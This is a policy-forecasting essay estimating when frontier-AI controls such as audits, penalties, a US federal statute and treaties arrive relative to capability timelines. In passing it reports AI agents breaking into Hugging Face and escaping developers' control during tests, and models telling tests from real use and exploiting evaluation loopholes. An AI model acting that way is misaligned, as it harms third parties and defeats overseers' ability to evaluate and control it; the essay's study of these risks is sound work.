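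A federal statute covers the whole country, so it should be compared with the eleven cases where only rules for all of the United States or all of the EU were counted. Each of those rules took at least 11 years, so S(t) is still 1.

| Years since start | Date from GPT-3 | Date from ChatGPT | Chance of audits by then | Chance of a federal statute by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | mid-2029 | late 2031 | 11% | 0% |
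| 11 | mid-2031 | late 2033 | 22% | 10% |
| 12 | mid-2032 | late 2034 | 33% | 20% |
| 13 | mid-2033 | late 2035 | 56% | 40% |
| 19 | mid-2039 | late 2041 | 67% | 50% |
| 31 | mid-2051 | late 2053 | 78% | 60% |
| 34 | mid-2054 | late 2056 | 78% | 70% |

The probabilities are the same for both start dates because no past control arrived between 4.0 and 6.5 years.

For audits, the middle half of the distribution runs from mid-2032 to mid-2051 counting from GPT-3, or from late 2034 to late 2053 counting from ChatGPT. For a federal statute, it runs from mid-2033 (GPT-3) or late 2035 (ChatGPT) to the late 2080s, because the slowest rule in that class, the car safety act, took 67 years.

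The zero in the last column reflects a small sample in which no case was that quick, so it can't be the true probability. Ten past cases took at least 11 years to produce a statute. If frontier AI is exchangeable with them, it has a 1 in 11 chance (about 9 per cent) of being the quickest, and so of getting a statute before the eleventh year.

Even that class understates how long Congress takes, because only four of its eight observed lags ended with a federal statute. Those four lasted 13, 13, 31 and 67 years. Of the other four, two ended when American agencies used older powers and two ended with European law.

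### Audits already have a date

The calculation puts the chance of audits before mid-2029 at zero, but Illinois has already passed a law that requires them from 2028. A forecast based only on the precedents would therefore be more than a year late. The full lag includes the time needed to decide on a control, and Illinois made that decision in July 2026.

The audits could still start late or never start. The EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI by 12 to 16 months, and the American rule on reporting cyber incidents missed its deadline. Congress could also override the Illinois law. In my judgement, an override or a successful court challenge warrants subtracting 15 percentage points, and delay another 10, which leaves a 75 per cent chance that compulsory audits are in force by the end of 2028.

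None of the other four controls has a date fixed in law.

### The first penalty

California has already sued a frontier developer, but under older laws. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general filed suit against OpenAI over the July intrusion, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, about 700 AI agents attacked the site over two and a half days. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but publicly disclosed only 27.

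The suit came less than four months after OpenAI announced the intrusion on 21 July. A spokesperson replied that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The suit relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of $2,500 per violation. SB 53's maximum penalty is far higher, but that law apparently didn't cover the hack. OpenAI could therefore pay a lot without anyone enforcing a frontier AI law, much as ChoicePoint paid under laws older than the breach notification laws.

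A developer could also be penalized under SB 53 for not following its own published framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued in September that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The California Department of Justice says it is also monitoring whether the wider industry obeys California law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

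The first large GDPR fine came eight months after that law began to apply, while serious enforcement of the 1986 hacking law took about four years to begin. The European Commission gained the power to fine model developers in August 2026, so similar delays would put its first fine roughly between April 2027 and August 2030. I think there is an even chance of one by the end of 2028.

### Adjusting the forecast for a federal statute

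Congress has drafts to work from. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released one that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

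By then, Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the November midterms, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. Democrats won both chambers and take control in January 2027, which could bring a federal standard, according to Smith (2026) in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. But President Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and his administration has so far preferred voluntary agreements.

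These considerations are easier to combine using odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Spreading the 9 per cent evenly over the years before the eleventh gives a starting chance of about 8 per cent by the end of 2030 counting from GPT-3, or 5 per cent counting from ChatGPT. Each consideration then multiplies the odds, and every multiplier below is a judgement.

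| Reason | Multiplier | Why this size |
|---|---|---|
| Few developers | 1.5 | Congress can define and supervise a handful of companies more easily than a whole industry |
| Ready templates | 4 | Three states have laws to copy and both chambers have drafts, though most bills fail |
| Public concern | 4 | Past rules often followed a reported harm within about a year, though those cases favour harms that led to laws |
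| Existing powers | 1 | They speed up regulators but give Congress less reason to act |
| Hard measurement | 0.8 | A statute can require disclosure without settling how to measure risk |
| Rivalry with China | 0.7 | Legislators fear slowing American companies down |
| Lobbying | 0.7 | Industry has already narrowed the Californian law |
| Dispute over state laws | 0.8 | The same dispute helped block a federal breach law for two decades |

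Dangerous abilities in AI models are hard to measure. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so these abilities could go unnoticed before release. That makes it harder to write a rule that defines which models are too dangerous to sell. This measurement problem is a bigger obstacle to a licensing law than to a disclosure law, and either law would satisfy the definition.

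Together, the multipliers increase the odds by a factor of about 7.5, which makes the chance of a federal statute by the end of 2030 40 per cent counting from GPT-3, or 28 per cent counting from ChatGPT. Doubling any single multiplier would raise the first figure to 57 per cent, and halving it would lower the figure to 25 per cent. Some of the reasons for the multipliers also overlap, since much of the lobbying is about state laws, so I would put the chance only roughly, at about one in three.

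The drafts also link this forecast to the one for audits, because a federal statute that overrides state laws might cancel the Illinois audits without replacing them.

### Buyers and treaties

Large buyers may already have reached the majority that the definition requires. The shared questionnaires have had AI questions since 2025, and no one needs permission to add a page to a form. I put the chance of a majority by the end of 2027 at 70 per cent, and most of my uncertainty is about whether anyone will run a suitable survey.

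The nearest precedent for a binding international agreement on frontier AI is Convention 108 on personal data, which took effect about 21 years after computer databases came into use. The same interval would end in about 2041 if counted from GPT-3, or 2044 if counted from ChatGPT. One case isn't enough to estimate a distribution of waiting times, and Convention 108 didn't require two rivals to inspect each other's most valuable technology. Public concern could bring a treaty sooner, but rivalry seems to be the larger influence, so I put the chance of a treaty by the end of 2030 at only 5 per cent.

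### Whether the controls arrive before the capabilities

In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

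Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. From this they calculate a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent, even in their most aggressive model. Their simpler extrapolations put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

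The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives much later dates. The institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026 about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, said 2047.

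Multiplying the experts' two answers gives roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050. Differences in definition don't explain the gap between the two groups, because matching a 90th-percentile professional is in most respects easier than beating the best experts.

The table puts my judgements for the five controls beside those dates.

| Control | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2039 |
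|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory audits | under 5% | 85% | 95% |
| First penalty | 25% | 75% | 95% |
| US federal statute | 10% | about 35% | 70% |
| Buyers' AI questions | 70% | 90% | over 95% |
| International agreement | about 1% | 5% | 25% |

If the AI Futures Project is right, almost all of these controls will come too late. The Illinois audits begin just after the year in which it expects AI to take over AI research, and only the buyers' questions are more likely than not to be in place by then. During that year, developers would be subject to the EU's duties, the Californian and New York laws, and any work their new auditors had done.

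If the panel's experts are right, audits and penalties will probably arrive long before the capability. A federal statute is also likely to arrive in time, but a treaty could easily be late. There would probably even be time to replace a weak control. Audits that begin in 2028 might become demanding in 2039, if strengthening them takes the historical median of about 11 years between a first control and a stronger one. The experts see a one in five chance of the capability arriving by then.

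Both forecasts have weaknesses. The AI Futures Project relies heavily on an estimate of the speed-up at one company, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The panel answered before that estimate existed, and its forecast already looked slow. The median expert expected AI to manage 3.4-hour software tasks, with 80 per cent success, by the end of 2026, but Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

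Someone planning controls can weight the forecasts instead of choosing one. Even a weight of one in four on the AI Futures forecast implies a 9 to 16 per cent chance of AI that outperforms top experts before 2028. That is a large risk to accept on the assumption that institutions will have longer.

### Whether years are the right unit

A 13-year lag might mean something quite different for frontier AI than for aircraft, because frontier AI improves so quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it has fallen 13-fold a year. They compare this with the price of a new car falling from $50,000 to $296 in two years, and calculate that AI is getting cheaper 54 times faster than electricity did in the century up to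 1973.

If we scale time by how fast each technology's price changed, the 12 years that fire insurers took to set up an electrical testing body correspond to 12/54 of a year for AI, or less than three months. By that standard, even NIST's voluntary framework was very late, since it came 2.6 years after GPT-3.

But how fast AI prices fall depends on how they are measured. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses posted prices for more than 3,000 models. Comparing each model only with itself over time, as official statistics do for software, gives a fall of about 10 per cent a year. Adjusting for model quality gives about 52 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for the 13-fold figure. The price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models use more computation on each task.

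A price clock is also a poor way to predict what legislatures will do. Elections, legislative sessions and consultation periods follow the calendar, and cheaper AI has not made them faster. Calendar years are therefore still the right unit for predicting when a control will arrive.

Years are a poor measure of how much changes during the wait. The Illinois audits start about a year and a half after the governor signed the law. At Roodman and Bye's rate, the cost of a given level of performance would fall more than 40-fold in that time. If training costs also fall quickly, developers too small for the law to cover could soon build models as capable as the ones that worried legislators in 2026.

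### Harms that nobody can repair

Institutions have usually controlled risks by trial and error. When the 1838 steamboat law failed, Congress could still pass a better one 14 years later. An engineered pandemic, or a capable AI system that nobody could shut down, might not allow a second attempt. The historical sample can't include a case like that, because it contains only risks that people survived and then regulated.

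This objection is correct, but it affects how useful the first controls are, not when they arrive. For a catastrophic risk, a working control needs to be in place before the capability exists. The forecasts give dates for first versions, so even if they are right about when laws will pass, they are optimistic about when those laws will provide protection.

Institutions sometimes act on a warning, as they did for gene splicing. The July 2026 intrusions were a warning that did fairly little harm, but by early December they had led to no new binding safety duty. In the older cases, the median time from harm to rule was 1.2 years. At that pace, a binding duty would arrive in about October 2027, which would be too late if the AI Futures Project's forecast is right.

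### Several risks in one technology

Frontier AI also poses too many kinds of risk for a single estimate of how long control will take. Bengio and colleagues divide these risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, and the controls on each are at different stages. Fraud was already illegal before frontier AI, but protection against the use of AI to make biological weapons has depended partly on the companies developing it. Several of them added safeguards in 2025 because, after testing, they could not rule out that a new model would help a novice make such weapons.

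Forecasting each control separately solves only part of this problem, because a control can take effect without covering the risk someone cares about. A federal statute might require companies to report cyberattacks but not cover AI that automates AI research, which Ziosi identifies as a problem California has yet to address. Auditors in Illinois might check carefully for biological risks but have no way to measure loss of control.

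Ideally, a forecaster would estimate each combination of risk and control separately, but three groups of risk and five controls would require 15 forecasts from about a dozen past cases, many of which share a history. It is more practical to choose the risk first, then check whether each law's definitions cover it. SB 53's definitions, for example, apparently don't cover loss of control without injury.
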